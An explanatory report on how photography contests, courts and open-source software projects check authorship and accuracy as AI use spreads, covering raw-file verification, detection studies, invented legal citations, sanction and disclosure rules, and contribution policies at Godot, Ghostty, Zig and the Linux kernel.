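A photographer can usually supply better evidence of authorship than a novelist, because a camera makes a record before any editing begins. Many cameras can save a raw file, which holds nearly unprocessed sensor readings and details such as the time and camera settings. Editing programs normally leave this file unchanged and save the finished picture separately, so an organiser can compare the two. Most photographers also take several pictures of a scene, and the frames just before and after the winning one should show the same people or animals in slightly different positions.

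Painters and digital artists have weaker records than photographers. A painter may have sketches and photos of the unfinished canvas. A digital artist often has a file with the background, figures and shading on separate layers, but no device recorded a scene independently of the artist.

### Early cases

In 2022, Jason Allen won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair with an image from the generator Midjourney. He was the first famous winner with an AI-generated image, and he doesn't seem to have broken any rule. The category was open to art made with digital technology, and Allen had named Midjourney on the entry. The judges didn't know what Midjourney was, but said afterwards they would have given him the prize anyway.

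In 2023, Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI image and refused the prize. Hypebeast's *AI Prize Recipient Disqualified After Submitting a Real Photograph* reports that the organisers did not know how he had made it, but they said at the time that he had told them beforehand it was "co-created" with AI. If so, the case is better evidence of unclear rules than of judges' inability to recognise an AI image.

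Judges also mistook real photographs for AI. An Australian photo retailer disqualified Suzi Dougherty's iPhone picture of her son with two mannequins because it looked "a little AI-ish", according to *Genuine iPhone photo rejected by photography contest for looking ‘too AI-ish’*. In 2024, Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo, its head tucked out of sight, in a contest for AI images. It won third prize, but the organisers disqualified it after Astray revealed that it was real. They had apparently relied on entrants to choose the right category.

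In 2023, World Press Photo said it would accept AI-generated images in its Open Format category, but it reversed the decision after photojournalists objected (RightsTech, *The World Press Photo Contest updates rules to exclude AI images*, 2023).

### How well people and software recognise AI images

Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements on whether an image was real or AI-generated. Participants were right 62% of the time, and did better on portraits than on landscapes. If five contest judges were right that often and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 72% of the time. Judges may be better at spotting AI-generated images than the average quiz player, but they are normally assessing the quality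 of a picture rather than checking whether it is fake.

Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on art in *Organic or Diffused*, using 280 human artworks in seven styles and 350 images from five AI generators. Crowdworkers were right about 59% of the time, professional artists 75%, and 13 artists experienced at spotting AI images 83%. Hive, a commercial detector, was right 98% of the time and flagged none of the human works as AI, but it was easier to fool than the experts when images had small changes designed to mislead it.

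Both studies predate today's image generators, so people may well do worse now. Hive wrongly flagged none of the 280 human works, but that result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.1%. The 2026 Hasselblad Masters had 108,000 entries and 70 finalists, according to Alex Kesselaar in *The Week Photography Contests Lost the Plot*. At a rate of 1.1%, a detector could wrongly flag nearly 1,200 entries if they were all genuine, but fewer than one finalist on average, so it makes more sense to run the detector only on the finalists and ask them all for originals.

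### How World Press Photo compares the files

World Press Photo received 57,376 photographs from 3,747 photographers in 2026, according to its *2026 Contest winners announced* (2026). It demands originals only from entrants whose work reaches the later rounds. Under its *Verification process*, one raw file per picture is enough, but a photographer who has only a JPEG must send it as the camera produced it, with at least three frames taken before the entry and three taken after. Phone users must email the unedited pictures straight from the phone, also with neighbouring frames. Film photographers send scans of their negatives and a contact sheet. Anyone who can't supply the required files is eliminated.

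Two independent analysts then compare each original with the entry. According to World Press Photo's *How is manipulation detected?*, they load both into Photoshop as layers, align them and switch back and forth. Photoshop's blending modes make any differences stand out. The analysts also compare how light and dark tones are distributed, because heavy darkening can hide an object as effectively as deleting it.

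World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* bans generative fill, which inserts AI-made content into part of a picture. It allows some AI noise reduction, but not AI enlargement tools such as Topaz Photo AI, because they add detail that the camera didn't record. The organisers exclude an entry if someone has added or removed content, but the jury decides if the problem is colour or tone.

World Press Photo has published results for some years. The table combines its figures from *The 2016 Photo Contest* (2016) and *Technical Report 2024 Contest* (2024).

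| Contest | Entries examined | Excluded for altered content | Excluded for colour or tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 | 12 | 8 |
| 2016 | 174 | 7 | 26 |
| 2024 | 141 | 9 | 29 |

In 2024, it requested originals for 380 entries, about 2% of those in the three categories subject to the check. Its analysts examined 141, and 38 of these (27%) were excluded. In two of the 38, AI noise reduction was so heavy that it added new information to the picture. None of the listed exclusions was for a wholly generated image.

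The quarter of finalists who failed were not necessarily all trying to cheat. In 2016, the altered details were often tiny, such as a shadow or a reflected spot of light, and some photographers said they had mistakenly sent a version prepared for non-journalistic use.

These numbers also don't measure how many AI images the demand for originals kept out, because some people with no original won't enter and others will fail to send a file. In 2016, 99% of photographers supplied their files and the contest excluded two entries without them, but that was before modern image generators. The 2024 report doesn't give the number of missing files. According to the report, people suspected generative AI in three entries in Open Format, a category without the routine comparison, and the analysts cleared all three.

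### What other contests ask for

The Natural History Museum in London runs Wildlife Photographer of the Year, which receives more than 60,000 entries. In Discover Wildlife's *How to win Wildlife Photographer of the Year*, jury chair Kathy Moran says an independent consultant tests the original files and the contest obtains the frames shot before and after the entered image. Moran says AI will "never" affect the 100 winning images. No check of files can guarantee that, and she gives no figure for how many entries fail.

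Bird Photographer of the Year requires raw files, or untouched JPEGs if there are none, from everyone shortlisted for the final round. It can also ask for neighbouring frames, and it disqualifies entries that it can't authenticate. Nature TTL, a nature photography site that runs a contest, has almost the same rule and can also demand government-issued identification. An identity check would make it harder for an operator to enter under several invented names.

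For nature photography, details about the shoot can be as useful as the original file. In *The photography competition for planet Earth*, the World Nature Photography Awards reserves the right to ask for field notes, location details and a written account of how the photographer took the picture. An organiser can then check whether the species lives at that location and whether the light fits the time of day.

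Contests have generally moved from asking for originals only on suspicion to asking routinely. The British Photography Awards used to ask only when organisers suspected doctoring, but its director told TechRadar, in *AI will be a watershed moment*, that it would start asking for originals of all images considered for the shortlist. The World Photographic Cup's *WPC Rules & Regulations 2027* goes further, requiring national teams to have raw files ready for every entry. For composites, they must also have the separate elements, all made by the photographer.

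These demands can exclude honest people. An earlier edition of the Natural History Museum's *Enter the competition* excluded files converted to DNG, a common raw format, unless the camera's own raw file was embedded in them. A photographer who had converted an archive to save space and deleted the originals could not have qualified. World Press Photo's *2026 Contest Judging Procedures* exclude phone pictures taken in portrait mode or HDR, which combines several exposures. Many people use these modes without thinking of them as manipulation.

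### Winners disqualified in 2025 and 2026

Members of the public have caught several recent AI images that contest judges missed. In January 2026, organisers in Shanghai replaced a winning image that had deceived five professional judges, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Photo Wins Photography Contest, Deceives Judges in China* (2026). In July, organisers in the Chinese city of Hohhot revoked the first prize for a picture of three laughing sanitation workers after someone noticed garbled characters on their vests. They also suspended the contest, according to Global Times' *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified* (2026).

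At the Hasselblad Masters, online commenters noticed garbled text on a Coca-Cola bottle in a picture by one of the 70 finalists. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated ‘Photo’ Disqualified From Hasselblad Masters 2026* (2026) reports that company staff had chosen the finalists and the main jury hadn't yet seen them. Hasselblad investigated, removed the photographer and promoted another entrant.

Garbled text helps in deciding which picture to investigate, but Kesselaar, who builds AI tools for photographers, points out that ordinary AI enlargement can also scramble small lettering on a real photograph. Better generators will make fewer such mistakes, and the cases known so far probably involve careless entrants.

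A watermark can also be ambiguous. In the same week that the Hasselblad finalist came under suspicion, the lens maker Tokina withdrew the overall prize in its 2025 monthly contest because Reddit users found SynthID, Google's hidden AI watermark, in the winning picture. The watermark could mean that Google's tools generated the whole image or only that the photographer used them to edit a real photo. A video on the photographer's YouTube channel appeared to show the same scene. An original file could have helped show what had changed.

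The same is true of the disputed microscopy video in Nikon's contest. TechSpot reports that a doctoral student found what looked like an AI generator's watermark in the source image, and that other scientists saw structures appear from nowhere. Some said the winner could have settled the doubts by sharing the raw greyscale footage. Nikon has not said whether it examined this footage. Nikon Small World stressed that the disqualification was not a judgement of the entrant's intent. That distinction is sensible because originals can show that an entry broke a rule without showing that anyone meant to deceive.

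Asking for originals may not settle a dispute when a contest's rules are vague. An AI-altered picture of a ram won the "Neon Lights" category at the 2026 Maryland State Fair, which allowed entrants to "embellish" their photographs. The original photograph would have revealed the alterations, but not whether they counted as embellishment. *An AI-altered photo of a ram won a Maryland State Fair contest* (Bensimon, 2026) reports that the backlash led to new rules on generative AI.

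Video games are even harder to check, since a game can contain thousands of images by many people. In December 2025, the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes, including Game of the Year, from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. Its studio, Sandfall Interactive, had declared that it used no generative AI in development, but then confirmed that it had. The game was released with some AI-made placeholder textures, which the studio soon replaced. Judges who examined only the updated game couldn't have found them, and the organisers acted on the studio's own statement.

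### Where originals stop helping

Asking for originals works best when a camera recorded a real scene and the organiser has only a few finalists to check. Even then, someone can display an AI image on a high-resolution screen and photograph it, and the camera will write a genuine raw file. Cameras that cryptographically sign their files don't solve this problem alone. World Press Photo's published method compares the entry with the original, so it could miss a forged original that matches the entry.

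Asking for the frames shot just before and after an entry makes forgery harder, but an AI video generator could produce the same scene a moment earlier or later, so evidence from outside the file matters. After choosing the winners, World Press Photo has researchers check details such as whether a news event took place and whether the people named in the caption are in the picture. Contests for abstract or still-life photographs have far fewer such details to check.

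Raw files are less useful for policing partial AI editing. If a photographer removes a lamp post from a picture, the raw file will show that it used to be there, but not whether the photographer used AI or a hand-operated cloning tool to remove it. World Press Photo avoids this difficulty by banning the removal itself, whichever tool made it. That rule suits journalism, where the picture should match the scene, but it can't work for a contest that allows heavy editing by hand and bans the same editing by AI.

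Phones complicate the comparison because they process a picture before saving it. If a phone sharpens a face or combines several exposures, the supposed original already contains those changes, and the analysts have no earlier version to compare it with.

AI can already imitate some of the evidence that a person made a piece of digital art. Paints-Undo, a research tool released in 2024, takes a finished picture and generates a video of how someone might have drawn it. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Layered, from late 2025, splits a flat image into editable layers. An expert may still notice that a generated sketch doesn't lead naturally to the finished work, but an organiser can no longer assume that someone with layers and a progress video made the picture by hand.

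A contest for digital art could instead ask its finalists to change part of the picture while a supervisor watches. An illustrator who drew a dragon should be able to redraw its wing from another angle. As with questioning a writer, a skilled artist who used AI for this picture would still pass. An operator who can't draw would probably fail, provided the supervisor can see the finalist's hands as well as the screen.

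## Courts: making the signer answer for the content

Courts hold whoever signs a filing responsible for its accuracy, and they rarely ask for proof of authorship comparable to a photographer's raw file. Lawyers have long signed documents that junior colleagues drafted, and judges seldom care who chose the words. Most courts have treated AI drafting the same way. This approach resembles the responsibility statement that Staiman proposed for journals, but courts can enforce it much more easily because a judge knows who signed, can order that person to explain themselves, and can fine them or throw out their case.

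### What a signature certifies under Rule 11

In US federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every motion and similar filing in a civil case. People without a lawyer sign their own. By signing, they certify that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe the legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. They also certify that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will, and that the filing isn't meant to harass anyone or cause delay.

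None of this depends on how the signer produced the document, so judges already had a rule to apply when lawyers began citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which the lawyers cited nine decisions that didn't exist (Rodriguez 2026, *Harboring No Hallucinations*, Berkeley Technology Law Journal). Judge P. Kevin Castel concluded that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*) and fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had tried to hide where the cases came from.

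Rule 11 is harder to apply than this case suggests. An opponent who wants sanctions must send the signer the motion and wait 21 days, and can't pursue the motion if the signer withdraws the filing in that time. Judges can act on their own without waiting, but the official commentary on the rule advises them to do so only in situations "akin to a contempt of court", and some judges therefore require proof of bad faith. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, found invented cases with Google's chatbot and passed them to his own lawyer, who filed them. In 2024, a New York judge declined to sanction Cohen. The cases were as fake as those in *Mata*, but the judge found that neither man had acted in bad faith.

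### Disclosure orders and Florida's replacement for them

Some judges wanted to know about AI use before it caused problems. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that AI would draft no part of their filings or that a human would check whatever it drafted. Several of Florida's judicial circuits later required people to disclose AI use and certify that their filings were accurate.

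Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), everyone who signs a court document, including people without lawyers, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June 2026. Possible sanctions include a reprimand, costs, striking out the document, contempt and dismissal of the case. In an accompanying order, the court called lower courts' existing AI requirements reasonable but a "patchwork". It barred those courts from imposing their own rules on disclosing AI use or certifying accuracy, though they may still warn people about the risks of AI.

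New South Wales has done something different for evidence, and its rule is a true human-authorship requirement.

| Design | Wording | What a court must find to establish a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure order (several Florida circuits, until June 2026) | Filers must disclose the use of AI in creating a document | Someone used AI and didn't disclose it |
| Accuracy certification (Florida, since June 2026) | Legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | A cited authority doesn't exist, or the citation is inaccurate |
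| Human-authorship requirement (New South Wales) | "Gen AI must not be used in generating the content of affidavits" | AI generated some of the content |

The accuracy certification is the only one whose breach a court can establish from the filing and a law library. The new line in Florida's rule doesn't mention AI, so it also applies to a lawyer who invents a case without using AI. It is stricter than Rule 11 in one respect. Florida's signers vouch for the "good grounds" behind a document only to the best of their knowledge, but they vouch for the authorities without that qualification. A lawyer who sincerely believed a fake case was real has still made a false representation, although the judge can choose not to punish it.

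Rodriguez cites the legal scholar Raymond Brescia, who argues that disclosure rules complement sanctions because some harms are better prevented than punished. A judge who knows that AI drafted a brief can check it more carefully, and a lawyer filling in the disclosure form may remember to do the same. But careless lawyers are the most likely to file invented cases, and they may also neglect the form. A judge who checks only the declared briefs will also scrutinize honest lawyers more. Florida's design avoids both problems, but it doesn't warn the judge that AI drafted a brief.

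New York's court system has a rule somewhere in between. *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (Black, 2026) reports that lawyers and parties who plan to use AI must understand its capabilities and limitations, and must make sure their submissions are accurate and contain no fictitious authorities. A court can check the submissions much as it would in Florida, but it can hardly check whether filers understand AI, except by questioning someone who has already filed something wrong.

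### Why witnesses must use their own words

The soundness of a legal argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, and the judge can check it by reading the cited decisions, following the reasoning and hearing the other side's reply. Testimony is different because the court often has no other access to what the witness saw. If a witness would have written "I think he had something in his hand" and AI suggests "he was holding a weapon", the second version may be easier to read, but it hides the witness's doubt from the court. The witness might sign it anyway, without noticing the change or because it sounds better.

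Someone other than the witness may draft a witness statement. In England, police officers and lawyers routinely do so, as Dolan and Hill (2026) explain in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*. It must accurately reflect the witness's own, uninfluenced evidence, and the witness must read it or hear it read before signing it as true. Lawyers were turning witness statements into argument long before they had chatbots. In *JD Wetherspoon plc v Harris* (2013), an English judge struck out parts of a statement for this reason.

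The New South Wales practice note is unusually strict about AI. As published in January 2025, the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) bars AI from generating the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references, which must reflect "a person's own knowledge, not AI-generated content". It allows AI for work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting, but not for altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing a witness's evidence. According to Bartier Perry's *Using Gen AI in legal proceedings*, a law firm's guide, the affidavits, statements and references must also state that AI wasn't used to generate their content, and experts need the court's permission to use AI to draft any part of a report. The state's Local Court adopted the note, along with any future amendments, from 12 January 2026.

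England and Wales may soon have a narrower rule. In October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended that witnesses to the facts declare that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. This is meant to keep the evidence in the witness's own words, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Experts could use AI but would have to explain its contribution in enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in their written arguments or name the tools, as Local Government Lawyer reports in *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The committee that makes the rules would still have to adopt these recommendations.

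The two designs would treat some honest witnesses differently. Suppose a witness asks a chatbot to rewrite a clumsy sentence, and the meaning stays the same. New South Wales forbids this because the chatbot has rephrased the evidence. The English declaration would probably allow it because the substance hasn't changed, but "influenced" is vague. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports concern among lawyers that the word could cover even routine preparation and research.

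The council's working group says its concern is the result of using AI, not the use itself. But the finished statement doesn't show whether AI influenced it, so a court needs some other record to prove that a declaration is false. Such records have sometimes turned up in recent English cases.

In *R v Gibson*, decided in September 2026, a police officer had uploaded a victim's interview transcript to Microsoft's Copilot and told it to write a statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal called this "deplorable" and said that no criminal case should ever rely on a statement prepared in this way. But it didn't reduce the sentence. The sentencing judge had recognised the statement as rhetoric and relied only on a few facts the victim had given in the interview, such as that the attacker wore a balaclava.

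The complainant in a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court had used AI to prepare a practice cross-examination, with suggested answers, which was stored on their phone. The trial judge treated this as coaching and stopped the case. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, as Legal Futures reports in *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026). The complainant had recorded their main evidence long before using AI, so only their answers under cross-examination were in doubt. Coaching usually happens in private, but here the jury could see all of it. The court still advised witnesses not to prepare with AI, and said that in an extreme case a judge might have to consider excluding their evidence.

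Cross-examination remains the main check on testimony. A witness whose statement is more certain than their memory may struggle to defend it in person. But the Lewes case shows that AI can also help a witness rehearse. A declaration that covers only the written statement would not cover the rehearsal, and the court may never learn of it if the witness deletes the chat.

### How many invented citations courts have found

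Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of legal decisions about material that AI invented, mostly fake citations. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The annual total rose steeply at first. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions as of late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. But Charlotin's quarterly counts for 2026 have fallen from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't regard invented citations as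 a major problem.

Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 earlier decisions in the database. Bloomberg Government reported only 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin has apparently added about 230 older decisions since then, or a quarter of the 944. If the third quarter's count is also missing a quarter of its cases, the true figure is about 500, and there was no decline by September. The fall in the fourth quarter is too large to explain this way unless the count of the newest cases is much less complete.

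The database also misses every fake citation that no judge noticed or wrote about. Other counts also depend on how people search. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 from 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). A barrister's tracker for the whole UK, described in Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 in October, but it isn't limited to 2026 and includes suspected cases.

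### Whether sanctions deter

Rodriguez argues that Rule 11 sanctions have failed to deter lawyers from citing invented cases. Judges have responded to similar conduct with anything from no sanction to removal from the case, and individual fines have ranged from $250 to $7,500. Lawyers save time and money by not checking their citations, and invented cases kept appearing after *Mata*, which was supposed to be a warning.

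The point about money is persuasive. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that checking a brief's citations takes two hours that a lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 an hour, and that one unchecked brief in 50 leads to a fine. Skipping the check saves $600 a brief, so the fine would have to exceed $30,000 to make skipping it unprofitable. But most lawyers have more to lose than the fine. A sanctions order names them in public, and a judge may also refer them to the state bar or make them tell their client. Someone representing themselves has no licence to lose, although in Florida the judge can dismiss their case.

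In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a sanctioned lawyer who seems to have had good reason to be careful. He led the AI subcommittee at a firm with its own AI policy and a training programme that had reached over 200 staff. When told that quotations in his filing didn't exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept his inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not penalise the firm.

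The rising count is weaker evidence than Rodriguez suggests. The number of decisions depends on how many people draft with AI, how often the AI invents a citation, how often people fail to check the citations, and how often somebody notices and a judge writes about it. Sanctions mainly affect how often people check. If AI use tripled while the share of people who didn't check fell by half, the number of decisions would still rise by 50%, even though sanctions might be working well.

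AI use has grown. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI at work, and Hicks cites one in which the share of summer associates using it rose from 80% to 96% in a year. Detection has probably improved too, because judges and opposing lawyers learned from *Mata* what to look for. Charlotin finds some cases through referrals, and the publicity around his database, which at first led to four or five interviews a week, must have brought in more referrals.

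For the same reason, the recent decline in decisions isn't good evidence that sanctions have started to work. If AI use doubled but models invented citations a quarter as often, the number of decisions would fall by half without anyone checking more carefully.

A better test would randomly sample filings from before and after a court toughened its sanctions, check every citation, and compare the change with that in a similar court whose sanctions stayed the same. The second court would show how much of the change came from better models. I don't think the present figures show whether sanctions deter, but Rodriguez has shown that sanctions are inconsistent and often small.

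Rodriguez proposes amending Rule 11 to remove the 21-day grace period for invented authorities and drop the bad-faith standard when judges act on their own. The amendment would also clarify what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves and let judges award compensation to the people harmed. Compensation would be useful even if it deterred nobody, because an opponent has to spend hours searching for a case before concluding it doesn't exist.

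### Why courts don't need an AI detector

It is easy to check whether a citation is real. CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, has a tool that shows whether a citation leads to a real case. Hicks explains that developers can also check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. A citation missing from the database may still be real, since no collection is complete, but the lawyer can then produce the decision. A novelist whose work is flagged as AI-written by a detector has no simple way to prove the result wrong.

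The other side in a lawsuit also has a strong reason to check a filing's citations. A lawyer who shows that an opponent cited a fake case damages that opponent's argument and credibility, whereas a journal's reviewers gain little by looking up a paper's references. Courts therefore get much of this checking without paying for it.

Until now, this has let courts catch careless AI use without asking whether anyone used AI. A fake case with a plausible name and a polished summary usually means that a chatbot wrote it and nobody looked it up. Judges can then investigate. Bot Mutiny describes an English insolvency case in which a junior solicitor relied on a chatbot and quoted a statute that didn't exist. The judge examined the chat logs and found that the tool had produced "nonsense". Journals and prizes can only ask for such logs, but a court can usually order people to hand them over.

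As models improve, invented citations will reveal less AI use. Suppose lawyers draft 10,000 briefs with AI and don't check or disclose any of them. If 4% contain an invented case, courts have 400 chances to discover the AI use. If the rate falls to 0.4%, they have 40, and the other 9,960 briefs look like any others. Courts would then have lost most of their power to enforce a disclosure order. They would have lost much less under an accuracy rule, because 360 of the 400 bad briefs would no longer contain the error the rule was meant to prevent.

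Even specialised products still produce invented citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools, which look up documents before answering. Those figures are for older versions, but they show why it would have been a mistake to adopt a rule that approved certain tools instead of requiring checks on their output.

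### Errors that are harder to catch

The mistakes that remain take longer to find. Someone has to read a real case carefully to discover that it doesn't support the point it's cited for. Florida's phrase "accurately cited" probably covers this kind of error, though a lawyer could argue that it covers only the reference itself. Finding out whether a later court overturned a decision usually requires a paid research service.

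Other failures may not break any rule. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes gave up points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A signer can honestly certify a brief with these faults, and the client who suffers for it may never find out. Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge quoted by Bot Mutiny, worries that people will gradually lose the ability to tell when the machine is wrong. If that happens, a rule that relies on signers to check the content would become much less useful, even if every signer were honest.

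Accuracy rules also don't limit length. The president of the Law Society, Brett Dixon, complained that judges now get "a rambling 60 pages from a commercial AI" instead of three pages from a lawyer. Every citation in those 60 pages may be correct. Sir Colin Birss, who led the Civil Justice Council's working group, has suggested a strict page limit for people who represent themselves. A clerk could enforce that limit without knowing whether AI wrote any of the pages, but the limit would also restrict people who wrote a long claim without AI because they didn't know what to leave out.

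AI agents make it harder to rely on a signature as evidence that the signer read the document. In Florida, every signer also represents that they have done so. Someone who lets an agent draft and file a motion without reading it makes a false representation, even if the motion is flawless. The court knows whom to hold responsible, but without a mistake in the filing it has little reason to ask whether that person read it.

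## Software projects: limiting who may submit

Unlike judges, open-source maintainers often know a contributor only by an account name, and anyone can open an account. Many are volunteers, and they can't fine anyone. Some projects have therefore started to limit who may submit code, and how much, before anyone reads it.

They are responding to agents that can write a large pull request in minutes, while a person still has to work out whether the change is correct, whether the project needs it and who will maintain it. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) describes a 19,000-line pull request to Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside web browsers. A member of the project's steering committee had generated it with Claude Code. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need more than 47 hours to read it. Over 80 developers backed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions.

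Tidy code is now weak evidence that a submission works. Maintainers of Metasploit, a security testing tool, said some AI-assisted submissions "looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did". Detectors help little, since even a good one misses about half of the files that contain AI code.

### Godot's policy

Godot is a free game engine with far more pull requests than its reviewers can handle. When the project announced stricter rules in June 2026, it said AI had made the backlog worse and reviewing less rewarding. Reviewers put up with tedious work partly because their comments teach a newcomer who may one day become a maintainer. The work is much less rewarding if the newcomer just passes the comments to an AI.

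| Rule | What a maintainer has to establish |
|---|---|
| People must write all code, and AI may help only with menial tasks such as code completion or find-and-replace | Who or what wrote the code |
| Contributors must disclose any AI help with code | Whether they used AI without saying so |
| No autonomous agents or "vibe coding" (leaving the programming to AI) | Whether an agent or AI tool did the work |
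| No AI-generated text in conversation, except machine translation of something a person wrote | Who or what wrote the original text |
| New contributors need explicit permission for new features or significant restructuring | How many of their pull requests the project has merged, and whether a maintainer agreed |
| A person must review and approve every pull request before merging | Whether one of the project's reviewers approved it |

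Enforcing the first four rules requires evidence of authorship, but Godot can enforce the last two from its own records. When it announced the rules, Godot was already automatically banning accounts for using agents, though a ban can reach only the agents that somebody recognises. It presented most of the other rules as future amendments.

Godot defines a new contributor as someone with three or fewer merged pull requests. If one submits a large feature nobody asked for, a maintainer can close it in seconds without accusing anyone of using AI. A newcomer can still hide AI use in a small bug fix, but that takes less time to review, so limiting newcomers reduces the harm when the authorship rules fail.

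This limit doesn't stop an agent from submitting hundreds of small fixes, and it no longer applies once the project has merged four of them. Jaeger, a tool for monitoring software, instead limits how many pull requests a newcomer can have open at once. That protects the queue better, but an operator with ten accounts gets ten times the allowance, unless something like a personhood credential ties each account to a different person. Neither limit would have stopped the Node.js pull request, because it came from a trusted insider.

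### Vouching for newcomers

Ghostty, a terminal program, accepts AI-written code from people who can explain it without AI. But newcomers can't submit any code until a maintainer approves them. They first post a short request, in their own words and without AI, describing the change and the reason for it. A maintainer approves them by replying "!vouch", and the project automatically closes pull requests from anyone without a vouch.

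Mitchell Hashimoto, Ghostty's creator, also released this system as a tool for other projects. According to Willison's *Vouch*, contributors can "denounce" very bad users to block them, and each project decides the grounds for doing so.

Maintainers can't tell whether a newcomer wrote the request, and an agent could write a plausible one. But a one-paragraph request takes a minute to read, and a maintainer can turn down an unwanted change before anyone submits code for it.

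Vouching also makes a ban harder to evade, because an operator who opens a new account needs another vouch. Yang and colleagues mention that projects could share their lists. This could strengthen bans, but someone whom one project denounced unfairly could then lose access to many others.

### Zig's ban

The programming language Zig has one of the strictest bans. Its *Code of Conduct* forbids AI-generated code and prose, as well as paraphrases of AI output. Contributors may not use language models to correct spelling, translate a comment or find bugs. If a chatbot advises someone on what to say about an issue, the resulting comment is unwelcome even if that person wrote every word. Zig's maintainers have no way of checking whether contributors follow most of these rules.

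Loris Cro, a vice-president of the Zig Software Foundation, defends the ban with an idea called "contributor poker", which Willison (2026) regards as the best argument yet for banning AI help altogether. The project treats each review as a bet on the contributor, who may become a trusted colleague after several imperfect pull requests. Even a flawless AI-written pull request is a poor bet, because reviewing it does little to develop the contributor. In a passage reposted on Bubbles, Cro writes that people who object that nobody can detect AI use have "completely missed the point of this policy".

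Cro is right that a ban can be useful without detection. It makes clear what kind of contributor the project wants, and many AI users will go elsewhere. It is less effective against someone who conceals AI use, because reviewers may spend months teaching that person before noticing. If the person becomes a good colleague anyway, the teaching has still given Zig the contributor it hoped for, despite the broken rule.

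The ban can also keep useful code out of Zig. Bun is a JavaScript program that Anthropic owns. Bun's developers keep their own copy of Zig and made one of its compilation steps four times faster. They said that, because of the ban, they didn't plan to offer the code to Zig. Willison adds, however, that a Zig developer gave separate reasons for refusing that patch, since the change has implications for the language itself.

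Zig also has a filter that doesn't depend on authorship. An outsider who wants to change the language must first persuade a member of the core team to file the proposal and champion it. This filters out poor ideas equally well whether they come from a person or from an agent that produces them in large numbers.

Yang and colleagues report that Zig moved from GitHub to Codeberg, another hosting site, and expected "fewer violations" there because GitHub promotes its AI tools heavily. Codeberg bans projects that are mostly AI-written, so it has to judge how much of a project AI wrote. A project's full history offers more evidence than one pull request, but people can still disagree about what counts as "mostly".

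### The Linux kernel's human signature

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accepts AI-written code but requires a person to take full responsibility for it. Under the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document, only a human can add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies the right to submit a patch, and that person must review all the AI-generated code and make sure its licence is compatible. An AI assistant may find a bug and write a fix, but it must test the fix, report anything it couldn't test and let a person submit the patch.

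As with a court filing, the signature identifies who is responsible but doesn't show that this person read the code, and an agent could have typed the signature.

Until autumn 2026, the kernel also had a disclosure rule. The September version of the Linux kernel document told contributors who had used AI to add an "Assisted-by" tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 recent commits carried the tag, though developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it on purpose. On the Linux kernel mailing list, one developer called the rule "not possible to enforce", because people can deny using AI and nobody has definite proof.

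In October, Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, proposed dropping the requirement, and the November version of the document omits it. Another developer, Laurent Pinchart, had argued that clear expectations are useful even if some people disregard them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejected rules against particular tools and sarcastically suggested banning compilers too.

Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers suggested putting this information in the cover letter, a message that accompanies a set of patches, instead of in the permanent record. Reviewers would still have it when they need it.

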